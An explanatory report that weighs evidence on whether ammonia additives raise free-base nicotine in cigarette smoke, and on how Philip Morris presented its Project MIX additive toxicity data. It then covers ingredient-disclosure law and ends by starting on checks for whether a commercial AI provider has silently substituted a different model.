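The formula describes a dilute solution in water, but smoke is only about 10% water, and the rest is a mixture of organic compounds. *Effects of Increases of Ammonia and Other Basic Compounds on the Transfer* (Jeong-Im, 2015), a memo written for the FDA's tobacco centre, describes three ways chemists get round this. Some dissolve the smoke in water and put an electrode in the solution. Some draw the smoke over an electrode coated with a thin film of buffer. Others measure the free and total nicotine and use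 the formula to calculate the pH that would give that share of free nicotine. Each method dilutes the smoke differently, which changes its acidity, so chemists cannot compare results from different methods.

When Philip Morris scientists tested Marlboro Lights, they measured a pH of about 5.3 in smoke dissolved in water and 6.27 with an electrode in the smoke. The formula converts these readings to free-base shares of 0.2% and 1.8%, a ninefold difference due to the method alone.

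Running the formula backwards, to calculate pH from the share of free-base nicotine, avoids the electrode. *Fraction of free-base nicotine in fresh smoke particulate matter* (2003) describes this method for Eclipse, an unconventional cigarette. The chemists used nuclear magnetic resonance to measure the free share in the smoke droplets, about 4%, and from it calculated an "effective pH" of 6.69. They cannot use this pH to check the formula, because they defined it to make the formula fit. The result applies to smoke at 20 °C and changes after the smoker inhales, as the smoke warms up and nicotine evaporates from the droplets.

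Watson and colleagues pointed out that the filter pad that collects the smoke droplets may hold on to nicotine, so measuring free nicotine in the air above the pad may underestimate how much the smoke contained.

Measured free-base shares also do not always change as the formula predicts. *Research Progress on Nicotine Control Methods in Tobacco Products*, a recent review, describes an experiment in which chemists treated cut tobacco with hydrochloric acid. The tobacco's pH fell from 5.19 to 4.23, and the free-base share fell from 14% to 7%. The formula correctly predicts a fall, but at those pH values it would give shares far below 1% and a ninefold drop instead of a twofold one.

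### What Reynolds said about pH

In the Minnesota trial, David Townsend of Reynolds told jurors that the amounts of ammonia in the company's commercial cigarettes had not raised the pH of their smoke. He also cited the Surgeon General's 1979 report, which said that American cigarettes contained little free nicotine. According to a company memo reported by the Minnesota Daily, measurements from 1974 showed little difference in pH between Camel Filters, which had ammoniated tobacco, and Winstons, which did not yet have it.

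This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Camel Filters and Winstons were different brands, so other differences between them could have hidden an effect of ammonia. "Little difference" is also vague, since even a pH rise from 6.0 to 6.2 would increase the free share of nicotine by more than half, from 1.0% to 1.6%.

Reynolds had itself taken smoke pH seriously. Jeong-Im cites a 1973 paper by Claude Teague whose title refers to a "correlation of smoke pH" with nicotine impact and cigarette sales. The company's critics could use Teague against Townsend, but both men relied on the same kind of measurement. If smoke pH is too crude to show that ammonia had no effect, it can't show that free nicotine increased Marlboro sales either.

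### Ammonia and nicotine in the smoke

Pankow, a chemist at the Oregon Graduate Institute, took an approach that did not depend on pH. Only free-base nicotine evaporates, so ammonia should move nicotine out of the smoke's droplets and into the gas around them. In *Conversion of Nicotine in Tobacco Smoke to Its Volatile and Available Free-Base Form*, Pankow, Mader and colleagues (1997) found that when the gas contained about 100 parts per million of ammonia, the ratio of nicotine in the droplets to nicotine in the gas fell more than a hundredfold. They expected this to make nicotine more available to the smoker, because gas settles in the airways more readily than droplets do.

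Their figures allow a rough calculation of how nicotine divides between droplets and gas when someone inhales. If all the nicotine is free, the partitioning constant at body temperature is 10^−5.97 cubic metres per microgram. Multiplying that by the density of inhaled smoke, 3 million micrograms per cubic metre, gives 3.2, so the droplets hold 3.2 times as much nicotine as the gas. The gas therefore holds 1 part in 4.2, or about 24% (Pankow and colleagues give about 25%). If only 3% of the nicotine is free, the droplets hold about 107 times as much as the gas (3.2 / 0.03), and the gas holds less than 1%. If 9% is free, the gas holds about 2.7%. These are only the initial shares, because more nicotine evaporates from the droplets as nicotine from the gas settles on the airway.

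In the news agency report *Ammonia boosts nicotine from smoke*, Perkins (1997) wrote that ammonia could boost the availability of nicotine from smoke up to 100 times. That figure described the change in the balance of nicotine between droplets and gas. It did not mean a dose 100 times larger, as a reader could easily assume, because smokers also absorb nicotine from the droplets. Pankow cautioned in the same report that it would take more work to prove that smokers absorb the nicotine faster.

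The experiment also used more ammonia than an ordinary puff seems to contain. When Watson and colleagues smoked standard research cigarettes by machine, an average of 3.74 micrograms of ammonia per cigarette passed through the pad as gas. If the machine took nine puffs of 35 millilitres, that is about 17 parts per million, a sixth of the level Pankow and colleagues used. Even if all the ammonia in the smoke had been gas, the level would have been about 55 parts per million. These rough estimates suggest that the laboratory result shows what ammonia can do in smoke, but that a smoker would get a smaller effect.

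Chen (2006), *The Gas/Particle Partitioning of Ammonia and Nicotine in Mainstream Tobacco Smoke*, reports work by Cai Chen, a doctoral student of Pankow's, on products then on sale. Chen machine-smoked eleven brands of cigarettes and two brands of cigar-like products, and measured the ammonia and nicotine in the gas and in the droplets. Products that delivered more ammonia tended to have more of their nicotine in the gas, as the theory predicts. But the brands also differed in tobacco, paper and filter, so ammonia may not have caused the whole pattern.

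Chen also found that the usual way of measuring ammonia can overstate it, because water, especially acidic water, breaks down other compounds in the droplets and releases more ammonia. Chen avoided this by using 2-propanol, an alcohol, as the solvent. Watson and colleagues later used dilute sulphuric acid, so they may have overstated the ammonia in the droplets, which would make the estimate of 55 parts per million too high.

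According to Jeong-Im, Philip Morris scientists tested this by making four versions of Marlboro Lights with fewer and fewer of the usual ingredients in the reconstituted sheet. Ammonia fell from 2.10 milligrams per cigarette to about 1.1 in the tobacco, and from 14.9 micrograms to 8.5 in the smoke. The electrode reading fell only from 6.27 to 6.19. Nicotine yield stayed between 0.78 and 0.83 milligrams and was highest in the version with no additives. In an earlier study of Marlboro Lights, Ellis and colleagues (1999) varied the ammonia in the blend from 0.12% to 0.31% and also found no significant change in smoke pH or nicotine yield.

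In *The ability of the FTC method to quantify nicotine*, Callicutt, Cox and Farthing (2006) tested at Philip Morris whether the machine might miss free nicotine released by ammonia because it evaporated through the pad. The pad caught more than 99% of the nicotine in the smoke. A more serious objection to the machine measurements is that a steady total does not show how much of the nicotine is free. The unchanged pH is evidence about that, but only as far as the electrode can be trusted.

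Philip Morris also had a result that points the other way. In 1991 one of its scientists, D. C. Watson, reported tests using denuders, tubes whose acid-coated walls catch nicotine gas while droplets pass through. The walls caught more nicotine when the tobacco had been treated with ammonia. Pankow and colleagues publicly reported a similar result six years later.

A moderate change in ammonia has little effect on smoke pH, and Lauterbach and colleagues offer a possible explanation. When the compounds that ammonia forms with sugars in the tobacco burn, they break down into acids such as acetic acid, which would cancel some of the ammonia. Burning tobacco also produces ammonia of its own. Inaba, Uchiyama and Kunugita (2018), in *Spectrophotometric determination of ammonia levels in tobacco fillers of and sidestream smoke*, tested 35 brands sold in Japan. American Spirit Light had the least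 ammonia in its tobacco, but it gave off the most ammonia from its burning end among the four brands whose smoke they tested. Smoke from the burning end drifts into the room and is not the smoke in a puff, but the result shows that the amount of ammonia in tobacco poorly predicts the amount released by burning.

Makers can also increase free nicotine without adding anything. Chen cites a 1981 experiment by Klus and colleagues on cigarettes that differed only in filter ventilation. As ventilation rose from zero to 70%, the smoke pH of the fifth puff rose from 6.48 to 7.17, and the researchers estimated that the free-base share rose from about 4% to 17%. (Their figures imply a pKa of about 7.85. With a pKa of 8, the shares would be 3% and 13%.) If that is right, holes in the filter can affect free nicotine much more than halving the ammonia in a Marlboro Light did. But smokers often cover the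 holes with their lips or fingers. Lauterbach, Bao and colleagues (2010), in *Determination of free-base nicotine in the particulate phase of mainstream cigarette smoke*, found that intense smoking conditions cancelled the effects of blend and design on free nicotine.

### What reached smokers' blood

*Effect of ammonia in cigarette tobacco on nicotine absorption in human smokers* (van Amsterdam, Sleijffers and colleagues, 2011) reports the best-known human trial, which was done in the Netherlands. In it, 51 regular smokers smoked one cigarette of each of two commercial brands on two occasions. Caballero Smooth Flavor had 0.89 milligrams of ammonium per gram of tobacco, and Gauloises Brunes had 3.43, 3.8 times as much. The packs of both brands listed 0.7 milligrams of nicotine. The smokers took six puffs, 30 seconds apart, and held each for 7 seconds before breathing out. The researchers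 monitored puff volume and took blood samples over time. The total amount of nicotine the smokers absorbed did not differ between the brands.

Each smoker served as his or her own comparison, which removed differences between people in how fast they clear nicotine, and the fixed puffing stopped anyone from smoking one brand harder than the other. Two of the researchers had also worked on Willems, Rambali and colleagues (2006), *Significance of ammonium compounds on nicotine exposure to cigarette smokers*, which treated the industry's claim that it used ammonia only for flavour, processing and smoothness as something to test against the evidence. But the brands differed in more than ammonium, so if Gauloises smoke released nicotine less readily for some other reason, that could have hidden a small effect of ammonia.

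Inaba and colleagues criticise the Dutch trial because it included no cigarette with very little ammonia, and they conclude that the influence of ammonia on absorption is still unknown. The 35 brands they tested averaged 0.87 milligrams of ammonia per gram of tobacco, almost the same as the trial's "low" cigarette. American Spirit brands averaged 0.30, and Canadian brands in an earlier study averaged 0.26. The trial therefore compared an ordinary amount of ammonia with a very large one. It could not rule out that the first fraction of a milligram affects absorption and the rest adds nothing.

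That possibility seems unlikely, because free nicotine should keep rising with ammonia and not level off at such low shares. But only a trial with a low-ammonia cigarette could rule it out.

Jeong-Im describes two other trials that came closer to isolating ammonia, because the researchers had cigarettes made for the purpose. In 2004 Armitage and colleagues gave ten smokers three cigarettes with the same leaf, paper, filter and ventilation. The control had 16 micrograms of ammonia in its smoke, a version with the ammonia salt DAP had 26, and a version with urea had 38. The smokers held the smoke in their mouths, inhaled it shallowly with 75 millilitres of air, or inhaled it normally with 500. Nicotine in blood from their veins did not differ significantly between the cigarettes in any of the three conditions, but a trial of ten people could easily have missed a modest difference.

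In 2012 McKinney and colleagues tested 34 smokers with two cigarettes, one without reconstituted tobacco and one with 20% reconstituted tobacco that included DAP. The second cigarette's smoke had nearly twice as much ammonia. This time the researchers sampled blood from an artery for about a minute after each puff, at first almost every second. Nicotine levels again did not differ significantly between the two cigarettes.

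Jeong-Im found that none of these studies included a positive control, a cigarette with so much ammonia that free nicotine was bound to rise. Without one, a finding of no difference could mean that ammonia has no effect on uptake, or that the cigarettes never differed enough in free nicotine to test it. The pH values in the studies ranged only from 5.3 to 6.3, where the formula gives free shares between 0.2% and 2%. Many of the cigarettes also had heavily ventilated filters, which may have masked an effect. None of the trials tested Marlboros from the years when the brand overtook Winston.

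### Why the total dose may hardly change

Ammonia probably has little effect on the total nicotine smokers absorb, because they already absorb most of the nicotine in smoke. Tobacco in Australia's *Additives that increase the addictiveness of tobacco products* reports that they absorb 80% to 90% of it through the lungs. Perfect absorption would therefore raise the dose by between a ninth and a quarter.

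The lungs can absorb nicotine from acidic smoke because the smoke does not stay acidic after it lands. *Possible role of ammonia on the deposition, retention, and absorption of nicotine* (Seeman, 2007) describes three routes into the body. A substance can settle directly as gas, it can evaporate from a droplet and then settle, or the droplet can settle and the substance can diffuse into the body's fluid, which acts as a buffer. If that fluid has about the same pH as blood, 7.4, the formula gives a free-base share of about 20% whatever the pH of the smoke. As tissue takes up the free-base nicotine, more of the remaining nicotine loses its proton and becomes free-base. Ammonia would then mainly affect where nicotine lands and how quickly it is absorbed, rather than the total absorbed.

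*Tobacco in Australia* reports biological evidence that less acidic smoke increases nicotine absorption in the mouth, but finds the evidence for the lungs less clear. Cigarette smokers mostly inhale, so the effect in the mouth probably matters more for cigar smokers.

### Speed and "kick"

Critics of the industry can accept that the total dose stays the same and still argue that ammonia makes a cigarette more addictive, because drugs that reach the brain faster tend to be more addictive. Nicotine from a puff gets there within 10 to 20 seconds. The Dutch team seems to have considered speed, since an entry on the trial register Onderzoek met mensen that closely matches the study lists its aim as measuring both the amount and the speed of absorption. Blood from a vein is poorly suited to measuring speed, because the nicotine has already passed through the body's tissues before it reaches the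 vein.

McKinney and colleagues' trial is the best test of the speed argument so far because it sampled arterial blood, which has just come from the lungs and is on its way to the brain. Its results count against the argument, but it is one trial of one pair of cigarettes, in which smokers inhaled through a custom-built device. Jeong-Im notes that the applicants for FDA review had supplied the article, which is a reason to want an independent repeat. Manufacturers' published results are not always complete. *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered* reports that Philip Morris left its measurements of ammonia in smoke out of its report on Project MIX.

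The sensation of a puff is a separate matter from the dose. *An Analytical Perspective on Determination of Free Base Nicotine in E-Liquids* quotes a definition of impact as a "sudden, sharp but short lived sensation" at the back of the throat. Chen describes British American Tobacco research from 1966 in which smokers' ratings of strength did not follow the nicotine in the tobacco or the total nicotine in the smoke, but did follow the "extractable" nicotine, meaning the part that moves from water into chloroform. In 1976 Hirji and Wood fitted an equation to such ratings:

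impact = 1.8 + 59.7 × extractable nicotine + 9.7 × other nicotine − 0.115 × pressure drop

Nicotine is in milligrams per puff, and pressure drop, a measure of how hard the cigarette is to draw on, is in centimetres. A milligram of extractable nicotine counts about six times as much as a milligram of the rest. For a puff with 0.1 milligrams of nicotine, the two nicotine terms add up to 1.12 if 3% of the nicotine is extractable and 1.42 if 9% is, an increase of 27% with no change in total nicotine. Extractable nicotine only approximates free-base nicotine, because mixing smoke with water and chloroform shifts the balance between the two forms. Even so, the equation shows how a company could believe that ammonia made a cigarette stronger, and be right about what smokers felt, while their blood nicotine stayed the same.

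Makers don't always want more free-base nicotine, because its harshness can put beginners off. *From Tobacco Cigarettes to Electronic Cigarettes* (Besaratinia, 2021) describes how the e-cigarette company Juul used nicotine salts, which are much less harsh, and quickly became popular with teenagers who had never smoked. Juul's product also contained a lot of nicotine, so a product can be highly addictive without a high free-base share.

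### What the evidence supports

Nobody now seriously disputes that ammonia can free nicotine in smoke. It is less certain that the amounts in commercial cigarettes freed much of it. Chen's data on brands and Philip Morris's denuder tests suggest that they freed some, but the tests on Marlboro Lights found almost no change in pH. The claim that ammonia gave smokers a larger total dose has the least support. Three trials count against it, and there is a good physiological reason to expect that result. One good trial also counts against the claim that ammonia made nicotine reach the brain faster, and no trial supports that claim.

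Official reviewers have mostly been cautious. Jeong-Im's FDA memo found no conclusive evidence that ammonia compounds at typical American levels substantially increase the nicotine available to smokers. The memo does not bind the agency, which argued in the 1990s that makers used ammonia for this purpose. Environmental Health Malta's *Ammonium Compounds* calls the evidence on absorption conflicting. It also argues that ammonium compounds do indirect harm by making cigarettes more attractive. The blood trials could not test whether this leads people to smoke more, because participants had to take six puffs on schedule. Inaba and colleagues report that the World Health Organization regards ammonia as a "legacy technology", partly because other additives can also make smoke more alkaline.

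These findings do not change what the companies' documents show about their aims. Brown & Williamson wanted its ammonia to produce free nicotine. But the documents cannot show whether smokers absorbed more nicotine as a result, and it would take a clinical trial, not the handbook, to prove that ammonia made cigarettes more addictive. The most useful trial would be one Jeong-Im partly describes, using otherwise identical cigarettes whose ammonia rises step by step until smokers notice an off-flavour. Starting close to zero would also address the point Inaba and colleagues raise.

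## Additive lists and the companies' own safety studies

Ammonia was one of several hundred substances that American companies added to tobacco. From the mid-1980s the companies had to report these substances to the government, and they later tested many of them for toxicity. The reports stayed secret for most of a decade, and the companies chose how to present the tests.

### The list in the locked cabinet

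The reporting rule in the 1984 law took effect in October 1985 and now appears in the U.S. Code as *List of cigarette ingredients; annual submission to Secretary; transmittal to Congress; confidentiality*. Everyone who makes, packages or imports cigarettes must send the health secretary a yearly list of ingredients, without company or brand names. Several companies may appoint one agent to report for all of them.

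The law requires a custodian to keep the information in a locked cabinet or file and record everyone who looks at it. Each reader gets a written instruction not to pass it on. Congressional committees may ask for the list, but the secretary must then tell whoever submitted it about the request.

The secretary may report to Congress on any ingredient that seems to endanger smokers, but cannot use this rule to order a test or ban anything. In *Philip Morris Incorporated v. F Reilly*, federal judge Torruella (2002) pointed out that the government could not even warn people about harmful additives in specific brands.

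### The 599 additives

The companies gave in to pressure from Congress and released the list themselves on 13 April 1994, just before the hearing at which their chief executives testified, according to the next day's Roanoke Times report, *Cigarette Additives Disclosed*. (Marcia Wertz, Stanton Glantz and two colleagues date the release to August 1994 in *The Toxic Effects of Cigarette Additives. Philip Morris' Project Mix Reconsidered*, but the newspaper report shows that it was April.) The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has a partial copy in a public database of chemicals, with 456 of the 599 additives, which it took from Wikipedia.

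The companies presented the list as reassuring. According to The Independent's *Tobacco firms publish cherished secrets*, Reynolds said that the FDA had approved 98% of the ingredients as food additives, which leaves about 12 that it had not approved. In May the Winston-Salem Chronicle (1994) carried a statement from Philip Morris that each of its ingredients was either a common food or something an official or trade body had approved or recognized as safe. The company added that health officials had "scrutinized" the ingredients since 1986, and that six scientists had independently assessed them and found none harmful as used in cigarettes.

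Both points were weaker than they sounded. The officials had received a combined list that did not name brands, which is a poor basis for judging any cigarette. Wertz and colleagues found that Philip Morris's law firm, Covington & Burling, had commissioned the six scientists' report in March 1994. The scientists may still have been right, but "independent" overstates their distance from the company.

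The approvals were for eating, but smokers burn the additives and inhale the smoke. Ron Davis, the chief medical officer of Michigan's health department, said the Surgeon General's 1984 report had described evidence that cocoa, harmless as food, made tar more likely to cause cancer. Philip Morris had known of the problem since at least 1963, when Helmut Wakeham, its head of research, observed that only published studies could justify a list of substances safe to inhale, and that few such studies existed. He called this "a rather formidable barrier in the case of cigarettes".

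### What the list leaves out

The list gives no amounts, and menthol and citric acid each take up one line. Philip Morris later tested menthol at 18,000 parts per million of a cigarette and citric acid at 44, a level it considered typical of commercial cigarettes. That is about 400 times as much menthol as citric acid.

The list also does not show which additives occur together. Its 599 ingredients form 179,101 possible pairs, and a toxicologist who wanted to test the pairs that smokers inhale could not identify them from the list. The list does not show what an additive turns into either. Some additives react with the tobacco in the factory, as Brown & Williamson's chemists found with sugar, and most of the rest change when they burn.

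The list does not give an additive's purpose either. According to Torruella, the companies used additives as solvents, preservatives, flavourings, pH modifiers and aids for making reconstituted sheet, among other things. An additive can have several uses. The ammonia salt DAP strengthened Philip Morris's sheet, changed the taste of the smoke and freed nicotine, so an official who knew that a brand contained DAP would still have had to ask why.

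For nicotine, the law's most important gap is that it covers ingredients added to tobacco but not the tobacco itself. Philip Morris raised the nicotine content of the tobacco in Merit Ultima by blending leaf, and Brown & Williamson did the same in five varieties with Y-1. Even a complete and honest list of additives for each brand would not have revealed either change.

### Project MIX

By the mid-1990s Philip Morris's executives thought regulation was inevitable. In July 1997, while the industry was still fighting the FDA in court, the company's research chief urged colleagues to prepare quickly for regulation. In August the company began planning Project MIX, a large study of whether additives make smoke more toxic. Most of the work took place at INBIFO, the company's laboratory in Germany.

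The project tested 333 additives in three overlapping groups. The first group had 177 additives and the second 277, with 117 in both. (That makes 337 different additives in the first two groups alone, so at least one of these figures must be slightly off.) The third was mostly menthol, with cocoa shells, licorice extract and corn syrup. Philip Morris said that it chose the additives to represent those it used around the world. Wertz and colleagues could not find out how it had chosen them or why it had grouped them that way.

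The company made seven test cigarettes, including a control that contained only tobacco. The other six tested three groups of additives, each in a low version with roughly the amounts in commercial cigarettes and a high version with 1.5 to 3 times as much. The exception was menthol, which was 18,000 parts per million in both versions because no more would fit. The researchers removed some tobacco to make room for the additives and keep all the cigarettes the same weight.

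INBIFO then measured 51 constituents of the smoke, a selection that the published paper calls "to a certain degree subjective". It also exposed bacteria and cells to the smoke, and made rats breathe it for 90 days.

The results appeared in January 2002 as four papers in the journal *Food and Chemical Toxicology*. Philip Morris's scientists concluded that the 333 additives did not make the smoke more toxic, even at the exaggerated levels. Edward Carmines, who led the project, told co-workers that getting the papers accepted had been "an inside job", because the journal's editor, Joseph Borzelleca, knew them. Borzelleca had sat on Philip Morris's scientific advisory board.

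Having a friendly editor does not mean the company's measurements were wrong. Wertz and colleagues, who reviewed about 500 documents from the litigation archive, thought the laboratory work was probably sound but objected to what the company had done with the numbers.

### How dividing can turn a rise into a fall

All the cigarettes with additives produced more particulate matter, the part of the smoke that a filter pad catches, than the control did. The increases were 15% and 13% for the low and high versions of group 1, 17% and 28% for group 2, and 13% and 16% for group 3. Philip Morris reported the other constituents mainly as amounts per milligram of this particulate matter.

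| Invented example | Tobacco only | With additives | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particulate matter per cigarette | 10 mg | 12.5 mg | +25% |
| Nicotine per cigarette | 1.00 mg | 0.95 mg | −5% |
| Toxin per cigarette | 100 µg | 115 µg | +15% |
| Toxin per mg of particulate matter | 10 µg | 9.2 µg | −8% |
| Toxin per mg of nicotine | 100 µg | 121 µg | +21% |

The second cigarette gives its smoker 15% more of the toxin, but a chart of toxin per milligram of particulate matter shows a fall of 8%. This happens whenever the toxin rises by a smaller percentage than the particulate matter. In the high version of group 2, where particulate matter rose by 28%, a toxin could have risen by 20% per cigarette and still appeared in the chart as a fall of about 6%.

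INBIFO's plan of January 1998 called for results per cigarette. About a month later, Wolf Reininghaus, an INBIFO scientist, told Philip Morris that the prototypes gave 10% more particulate matter than the control and 20% more acrolein, which irritates the airways. He said the difference in acrolein was not relevant after allowing for the particulate matter. Per unit of particulate matter, the increase in acrolein was about 9%. In October 1998 INBIFO changed the plan "at the request of the client", and from then on it reported results per unit of particulate matter.

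Dividing by particulate matter does serve a purpose, since it shows whether a given quantity of smoke has become more poisonous. When other scientists criticised the papers in a letter to the journal, Philip Morris replied that the method matched the way it had run the animal and cell tests, and that people choose a cigarette by its tar and taste. There was also no standard to follow. About a decade later, the review *Scientific assessment of the use of sugars as cigarette tobacco ingredients* still reported no generally accepted regulatory guidance for assessing cigarette ingredients.

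Wertz and colleagues answered the second reason by arguing that people smoke whole cigarettes, generally to get a certain amount of nicotine. This is the better argument about what smokers inhale. If two cigarettes differ in tar and a smoker wants the same nicotine from both, what matters is the amount of toxin per milligram of nicotine. The first reason would be more convincing if the company had given it before seeing the data. The letter proposed dividing by the weight of tobacco in each cigarette, which makes the increases even larger because the cigarettes with additives contained less tobacco.

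### What the reanalysis found

When Wertz and colleagues recalculated the results per cigarette, 31 of the 51 constituents had risen in at least one of the three groups, and 17 had fallen. Per milligram of nicotine, 37 had risen and 9 had fallen. These counts somewhat favor the critics, since each constituent could rise in any of three groups. The size of the increases is more informative, with 15 constituents rising by 20% or more, including arsenic, cadmium, lead, formaldehyde, hydrogen cyanide and carbon monoxide.

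The additives raised some smoke measurements and lowered others. On a per-cigarette basis, Wertz and colleagues counted 18 rises of more than 20% and 12 falls of that size. On Philip Morris's measure, there were 7 such rises and 24 such falls, so a reader would notice mostly rises on the first measure and mostly falls on the second.

The published charts also left out 19 of the 51 constituents, without explanation. Several of these were polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, a family that includes known carcinogens, and two of them had risen significantly in all three groups.

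INBIFO had also measured ammonia in the smoke, but the published papers left out the figures. An internal report from January 1999 shows that ammonia was significantly higher than in the control for the high version of group 1 and both versions of group 2, and significantly lower for both versions of the menthol group. Wertz and colleagues call the omission curious because they think ammonia makes nicotine more available. The trials on smokers give reason to doubt this, but none had been published by 2002. Wertz and colleagues found no measurements of smoke pH for these cigarettes.

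A careful reader in 2002 could have worked out much of this. The paper on smoke chemistry included a table of results per cigarette, and Wertz and colleagues drew their new charts from the published figures. The archive added the original plan, the date of the change, the client's request and the ammonia data. Without the plan, the choice of measure would have looked like an ordinary, disputable scientific judgement.

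### The rats

The rat study had a version of the same problem. The researchers diluted the smoke so that every rat breathed the same concentration of particulate matter, 150 micrograms per litre of air. The cigarettes with additives produced more particulate matter, so their smoke needed more dilution. This also diluted the other toxins, so the rats breathing that smoke got less of them than they would have if the researchers had matched the smoke by nicotine.

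Most groups also had only nine rats. In a two-year comparison of second-hand smoke with diesel exhaust, Philip Morris had used 99 rats of each sex per group. The published paper reported 26 statistically significant changes and dismissed them as minor and without a clear pattern. Wertz and colleagues calculated that 194 changes would have been significant if the same averages and spread had come from 50 rats per group.

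The figure of 194 shows that the study was too small to settle much, but it is weak evidence that the additives harmed the rats. Even if the additives did nothing, the averages of groups of nine rats would differ a little by chance, and the exercise treats every such difference as real. Going from 9 rats to 50 shrinks the standard error by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of 50/9). A difference of only 0.83 standard errors then becomes one of 1.96, which is enough to count as significant in a single comparison. About 40% of pure chance differences are at least 0.83 standard errors in size. Wertz and colleagues corrected for many comparisons, so their own rate of false alarms would be lower.

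But the study's small size also weakens Philip Morris's conclusion that the additives did not make the smoke more toxic, because a study that would probably miss an effect cannot support a claim that there is none. The tests on bacteria and cells do not help much either. All the cigarettes caused mutations, with or without additives, and these screening tests are poor at measuring how much worse one smoke is than another.

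### What Philip Morris replied

Philip Morris International replied to the 2011 paper on the journal's website in January 2012, and Philip Morris USA did so in March. *Philip Morris USA joins Philip Morris International in responding to our paper* (Glantz, 2012) quotes parts of the second reply and answers it. Glantz has campaigned against the industry for decades, so his account of its arguments is not neutral.

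Philip Morris USA said it had used classical toxicological tests and internationally recognised methods, "including group size recommendations". It cited a paper on the power of the tests, meaning their chance of detecting a real effect. Glantz and his co-authors replied that this paper supported their own case. For many measurements, the smallest difference the tests could reliably detect was more than 20%, and for some it was more than 100%. They pointed out that even a 5% increase in toxicity would be devastating among the 40 million smokers in the United States.

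The company also cited other studies that reached the same conclusion as Project MIX. According to Glantz, people who worked for tobacco companies had carried out all of them. British American Tobacco had a similar programme. Its scientists tested 482 additives, measured 45 smoke constituents, used ten rats per group, and reported in the same journal in 2004 that the additives made no real difference. Agreement among studies with similar designs means little if the design is too weak to find an effect.

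According to Glantz, Philip Morris USA did not respond to the point about the change of measure. If so, the company left the most damaging finding unanswered, though it had defended the measure itself in its earlier reply to the letter.

Wertz and colleagues went further than their evidence when they wrote that regulators could use the Project MIX data to eliminate all 333 additives, and that companies could then apply to bring back any they could show to be harmless. Putting the burden of proof on companies is a defensible policy, but the data cannot show which of the 177 additives in group 1 raised the lead in its smoke, or whether most of them had any effect. Philip Morris had the same problem when it defended particular additives, such as cocoa and licorice extract, in 2001 papers that cited the unpublished results, because Project MIX had tested these additives only in mixtures.

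Testing additives in mixtures had one advantage, since smokers inhale them together and they may interact. But Project MIX measured only toxicity. An additive that is harmless by itself may still do harm by making smoke pleasant enough that more people start smoking or fewer stop. An FDA advisory committee concluded in 2011 that removing menthol cigarettes from sale would benefit public health, mainly for that reason.

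### Massachusetts asks for the brands

In 1996 Massachusetts passed a law requiring cigarette makers to report the additives in each brand, in descending order of quantity. The state wanted to study the additives in popular brands and brands aimed at young people, and to see which additives smokers were inhaling together. It also suspected that some additives increased nicotine delivery, and that makers might be using them in cigarettes they advertised as low in nicotine.

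The law allowed health officials to publish the information if there was a reasonable scientific basis for thinking that doing so "could reduce risks to public health". The state's attorney general first had to advise that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking of property. Officials also had to give 60 days' notice, during which a company could withdraw the product, change its recipe or go to court.

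The companies sued in the same year. They complied without objection with the part of the law that made them report each brand's nicotine yield. But they argued that their recipes were trade secrets, and that the US Constitution forbids a government to take property without paying for it. A federal court blocked the ingredient rules in December 1997 and ruled for the companies in September 2000. The state then won before a panel of appeal judges, who thought disclosure would help consumers learn whether their brand contained harmful additives, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris v. Reilly*. The appeal court withdrew that decision, heard the case again, and ruled for the companies on 2 December 2002. Public Citizen's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly* records that 14 public health groups had supported the state.

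The two judges in the majority gave different reasons. Judge Torruella weighed what the companies could reasonably expect, what they stood to lose, and what the state was doing and why. Brands like Marlboro were worth billions of dollars, and publication would destroy the secret completely. He did not accept that a possible benefit to health justified this, and he thought a full list might hide a dangerous ingredient among harmless ones. Judge Selya reasoned more simply that the companies had a reasonable expectation of secrecy, so the state would have to pay them.

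The ruling rested partly on the difficulty of working out a cigarette's recipe by chemical analysis. The companies told the court that they had tried to copy one another's recipes this way and failed, because they could find a brand's chemical composition but could not derive the formula from it. They argued that working out the formula would be much easier for a competitor who also had a list of the brand's ingredients in order of quantity. The state did not dispute this. The companies' account fits the experience of Brown & Williamson, whose chemists had puzzling sugar measurements from Marlboro for years before they understood them. A chemist with an ingredient list knows what to look for, so the list would have helped a public health laboratory as much as a competitor.

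Torruella pointed to rules in two states that the companies had never challenged. Texas requires an ingredient list for each brand but does not publish trade secrets. Minnesota requires makers to report whether their products contain ammonia, arsenic, cadmium, formaldehyde or lead, and publishes the answers. By the late 1990s, people could therefore find out from Minnesota whether a product contained ammonia, but not how much or why the maker had added it.

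### Reporting rules in 2026

The 1984 rule, including its provisions for a combined list and a locked cabinet, was still in the U.S. Code in 2026. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is responsible for collecting, storing and analysing the lists for cigarettes and similar ones for smokeless tobacco.

The FDA has much stronger powers. The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009 requires makers to give the agency a list of the ingredients, with quantities, in each brand's tobacco, paper and filter. Makers must also describe the content, delivery and form of the nicotine, which would include changes from blending leaf. They must hand over documents on the health effects of their products, so a study like Project MIX should now reach the agency along with its internal reports. Wertz and colleagues urged the FDA to ask for every draft of a study's plan and for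 the raw data. The Act protects trade secrets, and smokers still cannot look up the full recipe of a brand.

The FDA gained new authority in 2009, and one of the first things it did was ban flavourings in cigarettes, except for tobacco and menthol. It did not have to prove that any flavouring was toxic. Guidelines under the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty similarly recommend that countries restrict or prohibit ingredients that make tobacco more palatable.

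In the European Union, the Tobacco Products Directive of 2014 requires makers and importers to report each brand's ingredients, their quantities and the reason for including each one. The makers write the reasons themselves, so a company that added something for its effect on nicotine could still give "flavour" as the reason. For certain common additives, including menthol, cocoa and licorice, makers must also study whether the additive makes the product more toxic or addictive, makes smoke easier to inhale, or increases nicotine uptake. Project MIX had covered only toxicity. Member states publish the reports, except for what they accept as trade secrets.

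## Testing AI models by questioning them

A commercial AI model usually runs on the seller's computers. The buyer sends prompts through a website or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another) and gets text back.

The text a model returns also depends on whoever runs it, who chooses how random the wording is, whether to penalise repetition, and what standing instructions to put before each conversation. Honest companies make these choices too, usually without documenting them, according to *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies. Two companies selling the same model can therefore return different text, much as Philip Morris's factories once made Marlboro by different processes. A company can also change its settings without telling anyone, so a test describes the service only on the day it was run.

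A provider can even swap the model, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. For example, a customer pays for Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta with published weights. Without telling the customer, the provider answers with a version about a sixth of the size, or with a copy whose weights it has rounded to save memory.

### Checking which model is answering

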